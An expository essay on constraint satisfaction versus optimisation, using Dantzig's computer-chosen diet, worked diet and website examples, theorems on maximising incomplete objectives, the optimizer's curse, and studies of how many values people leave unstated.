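# Constraint satisfaction or optimisation: choosing well when many of your values are unstated

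## Finding an acceptable plan and finding the best plan

Constraint satisfaction and optimisation are two ways to make a decision from a written description of it. In constraint satisfaction, the decision maker lists requirements and accepts a plan that meets all of them. In optimisation, the decision maker also names a quantity, such as cost or profit, and looks for the plan with the most or the least of it. Both are standard tools of operations research, the branch of applied mathematics that deals with planning. Companies use them to draw up work rosters, size the parts of electronic circuits and divide money among investments.

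People rarely manage to write down everything they care about, and how much an omission matters depends a good deal on which procedure they use. George Dantzig, the American mathematician who invented one of the main methods of optimisation, ran into this problem while trying to lose weight.

### Dantzig's diet

In 1947 Dantzig proposed the simplex method for solving linear programs, which are problems where the requirements and the quantity to maximise or minimise are all expressed as weighted sums of the amounts the planner can choose. Dantzig (1990), in *The Diet Problem*, recalled that the first large test was to find the cheapest adequately nourishing diet for one person, a question the US Army had asked during the war. The economist George Stigler had already found a diet costing $39.93 a year at 1939 prices, using a clever shortcut that didn't guarantee the cheapest answer. Nine clerks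 with desk calculators then took about 120 man-days to apply the simplex method to Stigler's data and found the true minimum, $39.69.

A few years later, when Dantzig was working at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation in Santa Monica, his doctor told him to go on a diet. He decided to let a computer choose it. Money no longer mattered, and the calories had to stay under 1,500 a day. Because diets leave people hungry, Dantzig wanted the menu that would make him feel as full as possible. Food tables don't list fullness, so he used the weight of each food minus the weight of its water as a stand-in. He had data on more than 500 foods punched into cards and fed them into RAND's IBM 701. His colleague Ray Fulkerson thought this was crazy, because they solved models for other people to follow.

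On the first evening Dantzig read the amounts over the phone to his wife, Anne, who found the diet "a bit weird but conceivable". The last item was 500 gallons of vinegar. His data source listed vinegar as a weak acid with no water in it, so its full weight counted towards making the diet filling, and Dantzig decided not to class it as a food.

The next day's menu was plausible except for 200 bouillon cubes. In the morning Dantzig stirred four cubes into a cup of hot water, tasted it and spat it out because it was pure brine. He rang his doctor to ask why the nutritional requirements had no upper limit on salt, when too much was surely dangerous. The doctor replied that a limit was unnecessary because most people had enough sense not to eat too much salt. Dantzig set a maximum of three cubes a day, and by his account this is how upper bounds on variables came into linear programming.

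After the bouillon, the next menu included two pounds of bran a day. Anne doubted that Dantzig would make it to the hospital if he ate that much. She said she would buy finely milled bran and allow him a couple of cupfuls at most, so he put an upper bound on bran. The following menu was almost identical, except that two pounds of blackstrap molasses replaced the bran, apparently because the two have similar nutrients.

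By then Anne had had enough. She told him she had been studying the menus and had found some good ideas in them. She put him on a diet of her own, and he lost 22 pounds.

Dantzig told this story nearly forty years later, with clear enjoyment, so some of the numbers may have grown. For 500 gallons of vinegar to fit under a limit of 1,500 calories, the cards must have listed vinegar at no more than three calories a gallon, which is far too few. But the exact figures don't matter much here. Each time, the computer correctly solved the problem on the cards, and a person could see at once that the solution was no good.

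### The basic terms

A *variable* is a quantity the decision maker can set. Dantzig had more than 500, one for the amount of each food. A plan gives every variable a value, so each complete menu is a plan. A *constraint* is a requirement that a plan either meets or fails. If the limit is 1,500 calories, a menu with 1,501 fails just as much as one with 5,000. A *feasible plan* meets every stated constraint, and the *feasible set* contains all such plans.

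The *objective* is the quantity an optimiser is told to maximise or minimise. In Dantzig's program it was the total weight of the menu, excluding water. An *optimum* is any feasible plan with the best value of the objective. Dry weight was also a *proxy objective*, meaning one that covers only part of what the decision maker cares about or stands in for it. Dantzig wanted to stop feeling hungry, and dry weight was the closest measure he could look up.

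An *unstated value* is something the decision maker cares about that appears in neither the objective nor the constraints. Dantzig didn't want to eat 200 bouillon cubes' worth of salt, but neither he nor the nutritionists whose requirements he copied had written down a limit. As the doctor's answer shows, the requirements were meant for people, who don't need a limit because they stop eating salt long before it harms them. Without that limit, the list was dangerously incomplete for a linear program.

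Vinegar got onto the menu because a number was wrong, and better data would have removed it. But the data on bouillon cubes were correct, since the cubes really are nearly all dry matter, and the menu was still absurd. Checking the inputs more carefully would not have fixed the problems with the salt, the bran or the molasses.

Finally, the *judge* is the person or group who inspects candidate plans and can recognise an unstated value when a plan violates it. Anne did most of the judging in this story, and Dantzig did some by tasting. They could object to a particular menu without having a theory of what makes a diet tolerable.

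The missing items were limits for a reason. Cook, in *Objectives and constraints*, argues that the two parts of a problem are mathematically symmetrical but that people find objectives much more obvious. Objectives, such as profit or energy use, tend to be numerical. Constraints are often things like "it has to be legal" or "people have to be willing to vote for it", which are harder to measure and easier to forget. Cook's observation comes from experience rather than a study, but it fits the diet well. Dantzig thought hard about his objective but accepted his list of nutritional requirements as it was.

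### The two problems written out

Meseguer, Bouhmala and colleagues (2003), in *Current Approaches for Solving Over-Constrained Problems*, give the usual formal definition. A constraint satisfaction problem consists of three things:

- a set of variables, *X*₁ to *X*ₙ;
- a domain for each variable, which is the list of values it may take;
- a set of constraints, each of which names some of the variables and specifies which combinations of their values are allowed.

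A solution assigns a value to every variable so that all the constraints hold. If *F* is the feasible set, the task is to find any *x* in *F*, or to show that *F* is empty. The domains in this definition are finite lists. In a diet problem they are ranges, because amounts of food vary continuously, but the same idea applies.

A maximisation problem has the same variables, domains and constraints, plus a function *f* that gives each plan a number. The task is to find the *x* in *F* with the largest *f*(*x*). The definition also covers minimisation, because minimising *f* is the same as maximising −*f*.

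The NEOS Guide, an online handbook of optimisation, has a diet problem small enough to check by hand. There are three foods:

- corn, at 18 cents a serving, with 107 units of vitamin A and 72 calories;
- milk, at 23 cents, with 500 units and 121 calories;
- bread, at 5 cents, with no vitamin A and 65 calories.

A day's menu must provide between 2,000 and 2,250 calories and between 5,000 and 50,000 units of vitamin A, with at most ten servings of any one food. The first row below is the guide's solution for the lowest cost, and the other rows follow from the same figures.

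| Menu | Corn | Milk | Bread | Vitamin A | Calories | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest | 1.94 | 10 | 10 | 5,208 | 2,000 | $3.15 |
| Slightly dearer | 5.5 | 9 | 8 | 5,089 | 2,005 | $3.46 |
| Dearer again | 10 | 8 | 6 | 5,070 | 2,078 | $3.94 |
| Dearest possible | 10 | 10 | 4.92 | 6,070 | 2,250 | $4.35 |

All four menus are solutions of the constraint satisfaction problem. Only the first solves the minimisation problem.

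### Turning each problem into the other

It is tempting to treat these as two separate kinds of mathematics, but each converts into the other without much trouble.

A feasibility problem can be turned into a maximisation by giving every plan the same objective value, *f*(*x*) = 0. All the feasible plans then tie for best, so an optimiser will return one of them. The textbook appendix *Optimization Problems* uses this construction in the form "minimise 0". In that version, the best achievable value is zero if a feasible plan exists and, by convention, infinity if none does.

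We can also find the best plan by repeatedly asking whether an acceptable one exists. We add the constraint *f*(*x*) ≥ *t* and ask whether any plan meets all the constraints. If one does, we raise *t* and ask again. The highest *t* that some plan can reach is the maximum. To minimise a cost, we set an upper limit and lower it instead. For example, there is an adequate menu of corn, milk and bread for $4 or less, but not for $3 or less, so the minimum cost lies between the two. We then try $3.50 (yes), $3.25 (yes) and $3.125 (no). Each answer halves the interval, and seven halvings bring it below one cent.

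One can also stop searching before finding the best plan. The *slack* is the share of the best achievable objective value that one is willing to give up, and the *near-optimal set* contains the feasible plans whose objective value is within the slack of the best. With a slack of 10 per cent, any adequate menu costing up to about $3.46 is acceptable. This includes the menu in the second row of the table, which has nearly three times as much corn as the cheapest menu. Stigler's pencil-and-paper diet cost 24 cents a year more than the minimum, a difference of 0.6 per cent.

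No quantity is inherently an objective, since the same quantity can also serve as a constraint. The wartime question was how to minimise cost while meeting nutritional requirements. Dantzig dropped cost and maximised fullness subject to a limit on calories. He could equally have fixed an amount of fullness and minimised calories.

So the form of the problem can't be what separates the two procedures. The difference that matters is what happens to the freedom left over once a plan meets the constraints. In the small diet problem there is plenty of it. Adequate menus can have anything from 1.94 to 10 servings of corn, from about 7.9 to 10 of milk, and from about 1.1 to 10 of bread. The cost minimiser uses up all of this freedom on cost. It sets corn to the lowest amount that occurs in any feasible menu, and milk and bread to the highest. If the person eating would have liked less bread, that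 preference had no influence on the result, because it had no place in the calculation. (Why an optimiser tends to push omitted values downwards, and doesn't merely ignore them, needs an argument of its own, which comes in the next section.)

In *From substantive to procedural rationality*, the economist Herbert Simon wrote of the diet problem that once someone has fixed the goal of lowest cost and the definition of an adequate diet, "there are no two ways about it" and only one solution is rational. That is slightly too strong, since two menus can tie. But 200 bouillon cubes was the right answer given what was on Dantzig's cards, so anyone who dislikes it has to change the cards or the procedure.

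The more familiar remedy is to add constraints. Locks (1980) worked out two diets for a moderately active man, choosing from 392 foods on sale in the supermarkets of Stillwater, Oklahoma, in January 1976. The first was the cheapest diet that met upper and lower limits on eleven nutrients. It cost $15.55 a month and contained 20 foods. For the second, Locks turned an unstated value into a stated one by adding constraints to make the food more palatable, and the diet became more varied. People disagree about whether it is sensible to keep adding a constraint each time somebody complains, and Dantzig's molasses is fair evidence for the doubters.

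A procedure that only looks for a feasible plan doesn't compare the plans that satisfy the constraints, but it still has to return one of them. Meseguer and colleagues describe the typical method for constraint satisfaction as a tree search with backtracking, in which the program sets one variable after another and goes back when it hits a contradiction. If the program stops at its first solution, that solution depends on the order in which it tried the values. A menu-planning program that tried large amounts of bread first would tend to return menus with a lot of bread. Asking for any feasible plan therefore doesn't mean getting a typical or random one.

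*Satisficing* means accepting an option that reaches a set level, the *aspiration level*, instead of looking for the best one. Simon gave the example of expert chess players. They cannot compute the best move, so they form an aspiration for the position and stop searching when they find a move that meets it.

*Sampling* means drawing plans at random from a set according to a stated probability distribution. Twenty menus drawn with equal probability from the feasible set would give a judge a representative picture of what the constraints allow, without favouring cheap menus or those a search program reaches first.

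### Telling which problem one has

Some decisions are hard because acceptable plans are scarce. Suppose a dispatcher has to fit a list of boxes into a truck, with nothing heavy on top of anything fragile and the first delivery nearest the door. Most arrangements break some rule, and a dispatcher who finds one that works will be happy to use it. The general form of this problem is NP-complete, which means nobody knows a method that solves every instance quickly.

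Other decisions are hard because there are many acceptable plans. Suppose someone wants to reduce the harm caused by blindness. They could pay for cataract operations, train guide dogs, fund research or record audiobooks, and they could do any of these in a hundred places. They could find a feasible plan in about a minute, and even a charity picked at random from those with "blind" in their names would satisfy "any *x* in *F*". But some of these plans do far more good than others, so this person needs a way to rank them.

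A practical test is to try to write down a few acceptable plans by hand. If an afternoon's work doesn't produce even one, the problem is feasibility, but if a morning's work produces a dozen that differ in ways that matter, the problem is ranking. Dantzig's diet, like the blindness example, is a ranking problem, because Anne had no trouble putting together an acceptable menu.

Adding rules can turn a decision with many acceptable plans into one with few. Google's *Constraint Optimization*, a page of documentation for the company's planning software, describes a firm with four employees and three shifts a day. Each day three of them work one shift each, and the fourth has the day off. That gives 24 possible assignments a day and 24⁷ for a week, which is more than 4.5 billion rosters. With no further rules, every roster is feasible and the manager could pick any of them. Each additional requirement,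 such as a minimum number of working days for each person, removes some rosters. Google notes that a problem of this kind may have no objective, because the aim can simply be to narrow a very large set of possibilities to a manageable one.

Enough constraints can rule out every plan. For problems like that, Meseguer and colleagues distinguish hard constraints, which every solution must satisfy, from soft ones, which a solution may violate. In the simplest version, Max-CSP, all the constraints count equally and the solution is the plan that satisfies the most. In a weighted version, each broken constraint has its own penalty, and the solution is the plan with the lowest total. Either way, the search for an acceptable plan has become an optimisation. When the boxes won't all fit, the dispatcher wants to know which loading gets the most of them onto the truck, so a method that can only show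 that the full load is impossible isn't much use.

This test also gives a rough idea of how much damage an unstated value can do. If only three rosters satisfy the rules, the manager can read all three and will notice that one puts the same person on every night shift. But no one can read through every way of spending a budget on blindness, so the options have to be narrowed before a person judges them. A maximiser narrows them to a single plan using only the stated values.

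## What maximising does to values left out of the objective

The cheapest menu of corn, milk and bread had the least corn and the most milk and bread that an adequate menu can have. Linear programs, in which the objective and constraints are all weighted sums, often produce plans like this. If the feasible set has limits in every direction, at least one best plan is at a corner of the set, where many of the variables can be at a limit.

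To see why, we can picture the feasible set as a solid with flat faces. From any plan that isn't at a corner, we can move a little way in both directions along some straight line without breaking a constraint. The objective is a weighted sum, so it changes at a constant rate along that line, and either improves in one direction or stays the same in both. We can therefore move in a direction that doesn't worsen the objective until a constraint stops us. Repeating this brings us to a corner.

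With *n* variables, a corner is a point where *n* independent constraints hold exactly, counting the limits on single variables. The cheapest menu has three foods and three such constraints: ten servings of milk, ten servings of bread and 2,000 calories. Suppose a diet problem has 500 foods and ten nutritional requirements. At a corner, at most ten of the 500 exact constraints can be nutritional requirements, so at least 490 foods are at a limit. If the only limit on each food is that its amount can't be negative, the menu contains at most ten foods, which is how it can end up including two pounds of bran.

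A linear program whose objective covered everything would also go to a corner, and that corner would be the right one. But an unstated value has no influence on which corner the optimiser picks. The computer scientist Stuart Russell makes the general point in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014) that a system whose objective depends on only some of the variables "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values", and we may care about one of those.

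Two posts question this. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* accepts it when maximising pushes variables to unusual values, but doubts it when they only have to take plausible ones. *AGI is likely to be cautious* objects that extreme settings are likely only if the optimiser knows its environment perfectly. To settle the disagreement, we need to know exactly what causes maximising to harm an omitted value.

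### Attributes that compete for one resource

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) worked out precisely what maximising does to values left out of the objective, for one kind of problem. They wrote about AI systems, but the mathematics is the same whoever does the optimising.

In their model, the world has *L* attributes that a person values. Each has a lower bound, and the person's true value goes up whenever any attribute goes up. Raising an attribute uses a shared resource, so the person can't maximise them all. Because nobody can write down all *L* attributes, the person gives the optimiser an objective that depends on only *J* of them. The optimiser then changes the world step by step towards maximising that objective within the resource limit.

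Their Theorem 1 is that if this process settles down, every unmentioned attribute ends at its lower bound. The proof takes a few lines:

1. Suppose the process has settled and some unmentioned attribute *k* is still above its lower bound.
2. Lower *k* slightly. Every attribute uses some of the resource, so this frees a little of it.
3. Spend the freed resource on a mentioned attribute *j*.
4. The objective has gone up, because it increases with *j* and doesn't depend on *k*. So the process had not reached the maximum after all.

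The optimiser will give up any amount of *k* for any gain in *j*, no matter how much the person cares about *k*. In *Against Proxy Optimization* (forthcoming in *Philosophy and Phenomenological Research*), the philosopher Sven Neth gives the example of a university department that maximises its publication count. Originality and significance take time and don't add to the count, so the department publishes many variations on the same paper.

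Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue (*A*), the quality of engagement (*B*), the diversity of content (*C*) and the well-being of the community (*D*), and true value is *A* + *B* + *C* + *D*. Users' attention and the space on the page are limited, so *A*² + *B*² + *C*² + *D*² can be at most 100. Well-being is extremely hard to measure and diversity is costly to measure, so the designers tell the system to maximise *A* + *B*.

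Suppose no attribute can fall below zero and the site starts at (4, 4, 5, 5), which uses 82 of the 100 units of resource. The table shows one path the optimiser could take, keeping *A* and *B* equal and reducing *C* and *D* by equal amounts.

| Stage | *A* | *B* | *C* | *D* | Objective | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 8 | 18 |
| No resource left over | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
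| Further on | 6 | 6 | 3.74 | 3.74 | 12 | 19.48 |
| Nearly there | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| Maximum | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

At first the optimiser only improves the site. It uses the unused resource to raise revenue and engagement until the site has 5 of everything, which is the best possible state. But its objective can still rise, so it continues, now by reducing diversity and well-being. The exchange starts at one for one, but by (7, 7, 1, 1) each further unit of revenue and engagement removes about seven units of diversity and well-being. The site finishes at a total of 14.14, well below where it began.

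If the designers also remember diversity and add it to the objective, the optimiser sets *A*, *B* and *C* to 5.77 each and well-being to zero. The total is 17.32, which is still worse than doing nothing.

In a report on the website of NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that accepted *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), one referee wrote that the theorem's assumptions of strict increase "are doing a lot of work" and that the results are simpler than they look. This seems right. Once we assume that every attribute uses up the resource, it follows quickly that an optimiser will strip any that its objective leaves out. Before applying the theorem to a real decision, we should therefore ask whether the omitted value competes with the stated ones.

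### When the loss has no limit

In the website example the total can't end up below 14.14. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's Theorem 2 concerns losses without any such limit.

The theorem requires that, for every level of true value *u*, the set of states that respect the resource limit and are worth at least *u* is *compact*. For the moment, this set is defined without the lower bounds on the attributes. Compact means that the set includes its own boundary and doesn't stretch to infinity in any direction. Loosely, if you push the world far enough in any direction, it either exceeds the resource limit or becomes worse than *u*.

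Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this condition holds exactly when incomplete objectives can do unlimited damage. Damage is unlimited if, for any level *u*, any incomplete objective and any attribute it leaves out, maximising the objective eventually brings true value down to *u* or below, provided that attribute's lower bound is low enough.

One half of the proof resembles the earlier argument. Compactness guarantees that one of the states worth at least *u* has the highest objective value. Lowering an unmentioned attribute in that state frees a resource that can be used to raise a mentioned one, which makes the objective higher than in any state worth at least *u*. An optimiser that keeps going must therefore end up in a state worth less than *u*.

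Neth accepts the mathematics but argues that compactness is the wrong condition. Neth's example has two features, happiness (*x*) and beauty (*y*). True value is *x* + *y*, neither can be negative, and the resource limit is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. The best state has about 3.32 of each. If we maximise happiness alone, beauty falls to zero and happiness rises to about 4.25, which is also the total.

Whether this counts as harm depends on where we started. Maximising the incomplete objective lowers the total from 6 to 4.25 if we start at (3, 3), but raises it from 4 to 4.25 if we start at (2, 2). Compactness holds in both cases, so Neth concludes that the condition is too weak to tell us whether maximising will make things worse. In this example, the floor on beauty limits the damage. If beauty could fall to −1, the total would be about 3.29, which is worse than even the (2, 2) starting point. If it could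 fall to −10, the total would be about −5.68, while happiness would rise by less than a tenth of a unit.

Neth's other objection is that compactness is too strong, because it excludes every value function with a worst possible level. If nothing can be worse than zero, the states worth at least zero include everything the resource limit allows. Without the lower bounds, that set extends downwards forever, so it isn't compact. But we could rescale *x* + *y* to lie between 0 and 1 without changing the order of the states, and someone who started at (3, 3) and maximised happiness would still end up in a worse state. Rescaling can't remove that harm, so the objection looks decisive.

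### Neth's balance conditions

Neth proposes two replacements. One, *Minimal Balance*, holds if every feasible state with the highest true value keeps at least one unmentioned feature above its lower bound. By Theorem 1, maximising the proxy objective puts every unmentioned feature at its lower bound, so it can't reach any of those states if Minimal Balance holds.

Missing the best state may not matter much if things still improve. Under a stronger condition, *Actual Balance*, maximising the proxy leaves us worse off than doing nothing. This condition holds if some unmentioned feature starts above its lower bound, and every feasible state that puts this feature at its lower bound is worse than the starting state.

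Actual Balance gives the right result for happiness and beauty. No feasible state without beauty is worth more than 4.25, which is worse than (3, 3) but better than (2, 2). Actual Balance also holds for the website at (4, 4, 5, 5), because the site started at 18 and can reach at most 17.32 without diversity.

Harm can occur even when Actual Balance doesn't hold. Suppose the website starts at 4 of everything, for a total of 16. Giving up diversity alone could raise the total to 17.32, as could giving up well-being alone, so Actual Balance fails. Yet maximising *A* + *B* gives up both and lowers the total to 14.14. For harm to follow, it would be enough that every feasible state with *all* the unmentioned features at their lower bounds is worse than the start.

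Neth also measures two losses. The ideal loss is the gap between the best feasible state and the one the proxy leads to, and the actual loss is the gap between the starting state and the one the proxy leads to. For the website at (4, 4, 5, 5), the ideal loss is 5.86 and the actual loss is 3.86. For someone who starts at (2, 2) with happiness and beauty, the ideal loss is about 2.4 and the actual loss is negative. Finding out and maximising true value is worthwhile if the resources it takes are worth less than the ideal loss. The model describes where the process ends, and Neth is clear that it doesn't show how soon things turn bad.

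As a remedy, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest holding the unmentioned attributes at their current levels. This works perfectly in the website example, because with diversity and well-being fixed at 5, maximising *A* + *B* stops at 5 of everything. But one of the NeurIPS referees pointed out that the world changes by itself. If a tree is growing and its height isn't in the objective, the system has to keep cutting it to hold its height constant.

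They also suggest changing the objective at each step, so that it contains the attributes that currently give the most and the least value per unit of resource, while everything else stays fixed. Under their assumptions, this converges on the best state. Neth and the same referee both object that working out those attributes requires the true value function, and anyone who had that wouldn't need a proxy.

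Neth's own suggestion, "chill optimization", is less demanding because it requires only a sense of whether life is getting better or worse. It involves maximising the best proxy available, stopping when things start to get worse, then looking for a better proxy and repeating the process. On the website, this would mean stopping around the second row of the table. Neth admits that even this can be hard to judge, because harm can arrive late and things can get worse for reasons unrelated to the optimiser.

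### Errors that look like value

Maximising can also disappoint people whose objective covers everything they care about, because they must estimate how well each option will do. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that someone who always picks the option with the highest estimate should expect it to turn out worse than estimated. This is true even if every estimate is unbiased, meaning right on average.

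Suppose two projects are each worth 100, and each estimate is equally likely to be 90 or 110, independently of the other. If we choose the project with the higher estimate, that estimate is 110 three times out of four, and 90 the rest of the time, when both estimates are 90. So the estimate for the chosen project averages 105, but the project is worth 100.

*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a proof of the general result that is just as short. The option we choose has an estimate at least as high as that of the truly best option, or we wouldn't have chosen it, and its true value is no higher. So we overestimate the chosen option by at least as much as the best one. Since the overestimate for the best option averages zero, the overestimate for the chosen option averages at least zero.

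The average disappointment grows with the number of options. If the options are equally good and the errors in estimating them are independent and follow a bell curve, it is 0.56 standard deviations of the error with two options, 0.85 with three and 1.54 with ten. With thirty it is about two, according to a textbook passage that Muehlhauser quotes in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

Real differences between the options reduce the problem, but more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. With three options one standard deviation apart, their paper gave an average disappointment of 0.22, but their *Correction to* the paper (2007) gives 0.54. At that spacing, one picks the best option 73 per cent of the time. With the options three standard deviations apart, the average disappointment falls to 0.07 and one picks the best option 98 per cent of the time.

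Gelman (2026) writes in *The optimizer's curse* that the optimiser's mistake is believing the winning estimate, and that the decision itself isn't necessarily bad. But when some estimates are much less reliable than others, the choice suffers too. A commenter on Muehlhauser's post made up an example with ten boxes of gold coins, each labelled with an estimate. One box was labelled 50 and held exactly 50. The other nine held 45 each, and the commenter labelled them 45 plus the difference between two random numbers of up to 20. The highest label was 60, so anyone who chose that box would get 45 coins instead of 50.

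Smith and Winkler's remedy is to use Bayes' rule to shrink each estimate towards the *prior*, which is what we would have expected beforehand, and to shrink unreliable estimates more. Suppose we know from experience that boxes hold about 45 coins, with a standard deviation of 5, and that the errors on the unreliable labels have a standard deviation of about 8. If we treat both as bell curves, the estimate of 60 shrinks to about 49, and we correctly take the box with 50. If all the estimates are equally reliable and share one prior, shrinking leaves their order unchanged, so we make the same choice but expect less from it.

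With a sound prior this works, and Smith and Winkler prove that it removes the average disappointment, but a sound prior is hard to get. If we had assumed a standard deviation of 20 for the number of coins, we would have shrunk the label of 60 only to about 58 and taken the wrong box. Ben-Haim asks where the probabilities should come from. A former analyst at the charity evaluator GiveWell raises the same question in Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer’s Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions*. An organisation with many past estimates and carefully measured results can use the method, but most charitable programmes have never had their impact rigorously measured.

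Shrinkage doesn't restore an omitted value either. If we shrink every *A* + *B* score on the website by the same proportion, the state without diversity or well-being still scores highest. Omitting a value is an error that makes some plans look better than they are, and a maximiser finds those plans by searching for high scores.

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) considers a finite set of states, each with a true value between 0 and 1, and an objective that scores most of them correctly. If no state is perfect, a single error can make the worst state the maximum, by giving it a score of 1. If nine states out of a thousand are perfect, it takes ten errors, nine to lower the scores of the perfect states and one to raise the score of the worst. An objective can therefore pass a strict test of accuracy and still be disastrous, though these results don't establish how likely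 we are to end up with such an objective.

### How much an objective would have to contain

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much information about our preferences an objective must contain before a very capable AI system can safely maximise it. In their model, the system knows its environment, and a designer fixes its objective in advance. The objective scores outcomes, not the actions that lead to them.

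They define catastrophe by comparison with two baselines. The first is a policy chosen in complete ignorance, such as that of a robot with an untrained neural network, which falls over and lies there. The second, which is far worse, is the policy of a highly competent agent that maximises an objective unrelated to anything we want. Performance is catastrophic if its average falls below a threshold, *V*, between the two.

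To stay above the threshold, they prove, the objective must carry at least this many bits of information about the designer's preferences:

(1/*p*) × [*V* log₂(*V*/*w*) + (1 − *V*) log₂((1 − *V*)/(1 − *w*))]

Here *w* is roughly the value that comes from maximising an unrelated objective, with an allowance for how much it varies, and *p* is the highest probability with which the agent could bring about any one outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. A small *p* makes the requirement large because any single good outcome the designer describes will probably turn out to be impossible, so the objective has to cover a long list of alternatives.

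The minimum depends on the values chosen. With *V* = 0.5 and *w* = 0.01, if *p* is one in a million, the minimum is about 2.3 million bits, or 0.3 megabytes, less than a typical photograph. If *p* is one in a quadrillion (10¹⁵), it is nearly 300 terabytes. Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying a single outcome might take terabytes and that the list might run to millions or billions of outcomes, which would be hopeless. They offer these figures as an illustration and haven't measured them.

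The proof also makes the severe assumption that the value of one outcome carries no information about the value of any other, whereas people generalise all the time. A second theorem allows the agent to generalise perfectly within groups of outcomes, but not between them. The theorems show that a fixed objective with too little information leads to catastrophe under these conditions, but it remains open how closely real systems fit them.

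Their third theorem, which they call Goldilocks' Law, is more encouraging. However few bits the designer can supply, some objective within that limit does better than the ignorant policy, as long as a penalty keeps the agent close enough to that policy. This requires that some of the best ignorant policies are sometimes better than others. The website similarly improves at first and gets worse only when the optimiser pushes further.

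### When an incomplete objective does no harm

Companies and governments maximise incomplete objectives every day, and most of the time nothing terrible happens. The models give several reasons for this.

Sometimes pursuing the stated values also serves an omitted one. A driver who minimises the length of a trip may also save fuel without having thought about it. Leaving fuel out of the objective is safe only if the two stay correlated as the driver optimises. Neth warns that a correlation between two values in ordinary conditions can vanish once someone starts optimising, since the optimiser will look for ways to get one without the other.

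Sometimes the best plan leaves the omitted value at its lower bound anyway. In another of Neth's examples, two features share five units of resource, and a unit of the second is worth twice as much as a unit of the first. Maximising the second alone puts all five units into it, which is also the best plan overall.

A poor starting point also helps, as it did at (2, 2), because almost any change improves on it. A small feasible set helps too, since a maximiser can't pick an unacceptable plan if every plan that meets the constraints is acceptable. When the objective covers everything and only the estimates are in doubt, errors that are small compared with the real differences between the options rarely change the choice.

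Finally, the total can still rise if the omitted value has a high enough floor. If diversity and well-being on the website can't fall below 4, maximising *A* + *B* ends at a total of 19.66 instead of 14.14, which is better than the start. A floor of about 2.3 would be enough to break even. The designers could easily add such a constraint, but only if they had realised that they cared about diversity and well-being.

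## Finding out which values have not been stated

A list of values written before a decision can look finished when many are missing, even if the writer tried to include everything that matters.

Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, measured how much. They asked people to list everything that mattered to them in a decision they knew well. Next, people read a long master list that the researchers had compiled, and ticked every item that mattered to them. Finally, they matched the ticked items to their own lists. A ticked item without a match is something the person cares about but left out. (Decision analysts call these items "objectives". Here they are called values, since most of them aren't quantities that anyone would maximise.)

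### How much people leave out

The first study was about choosing a business school, and the participants were MBA students who had already chosen one. On average, the 62 who completed it correctly wrote down 7.4 values and ticked 13.6 of the 28 on the master list, including 7.6 they had not written down. Students often omitted important values, with 71 per cent missing at least one of their top five and 10 per cent missing the most important one.

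Haste does not seem to explain the students' omissions, since Bond and colleagues found no tendency for those who wrote the least to omit the most. In a second study, 70 executive MBA students ranked their values a week after listing them, when they were less likely to remember which ones they had thought of themselves. They had omitted an average of 7.7 of their 14.3 values, and 35 per cent had missed their most important one.

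Students in the third study had yet to choose a summer internship. They had a week to think about it, with a reminder halfway through and encouragement to consult other people. The 28 who finished still omitted, on average, 7.9 of the 14.8 values they later ticked.

Bond and colleagues also describe Keeney's work with a real company, Seagate Software. When he began in 1995, the disc-drive manufacturer Seagate was putting the company together from about a dozen firms it had bought. Keeney interviewed 12 executives for about an hour each, prompting them with questions about customers, shareholders, society and their own careers. Their combined list had 39 items. The average executive had named 14 of them, or 36 per cent, and only one had named more than half. Seven executives mentioned making significant profits, but only one mentioned being a good corporate citizen, so the list would have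 lacked that item if Keeney had interviewed only the other eleven.

The managers agreed as a group that the combined list represented what the company wanted. That is a looser test than having each of them tick the items separately, so the 36 per cent isn't quite comparable with the students' results.

### Whether the master list suggests values

One objection is that the master list suggested values people did not already hold. Someone who reads "allows me to meet interesting people" may tick it because it sounds nice.

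In the internship study, the researchers asked the students to rate their values from 1 to 9 about five days after they had ticked the list. Values the students had thought of themselves averaged 7.4, and those they had omitted averaged 6.8. The researchers had also added an item that no student had mentioned, about mentoring other employees, which averaged 2.9. Improving one's communication skills, which only five students had ticked, averaged 4.7. So the students didn't give a high rating to whatever they were shown.

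This is good evidence that students didn't tick items carelessly, but it doesn't show whether a student cared about meeting interesting people before reading that item. The comparison with 4.7 is also a little unfair, because most students hadn't ticked the item with that average, whereas they had ticked all the items that averaged 6.8.

The number of omissions also depends on how finely the master list divides values. The internship list had separate items for enhancing one's résumé, becoming more attractive to employers and working at a respected company. A student who wrote "good for my career" might have matched it to all three or only one. But students were generous when matching. One counted "provides an enjoyable environment" as a match for making good networking contacts, which hides an omission.

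Some omissions are also harmless. A *means* matters only because it leads to something else, as a résumé leads to a job. An optimiser that pursues the right job doesn't need the résumé on its list, since it will improve the résumé as far as that helps. Leaving out an *end*, such as enjoying the summer, causes the damage described earlier. Bond and colleagues didn't separate means from ends, and they say they have no direct evidence that the omissions lead to worse decisions. Still, about half seems a reasonable working estimate of how much is missing from a list that someone has written without help.

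### Getting more values onto the list

In a follow-up paper, *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010) first asked why people miss so many of their objectives. They had 94 students list what mattered in choosing a poster for their room, showed them a master list and asked them why their own lists had left things out. Of the 78 who gave a usable answer, 49 per cent said they had concentrated on too few aspects and 36 per cent said they hadn't thought hard enough.

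The data from 2008 support the first explanation. Bond and colleagues divided each master list into four categories. In the business-school study, students listed on average 2.6 values in the category they covered best and 0.6 in the one they covered worst. If the omissions had been spread evenly, the figures would have been about 1.8 and 1.4. A list can therefore be thorough about career prospects and include almost nothing about daily life.

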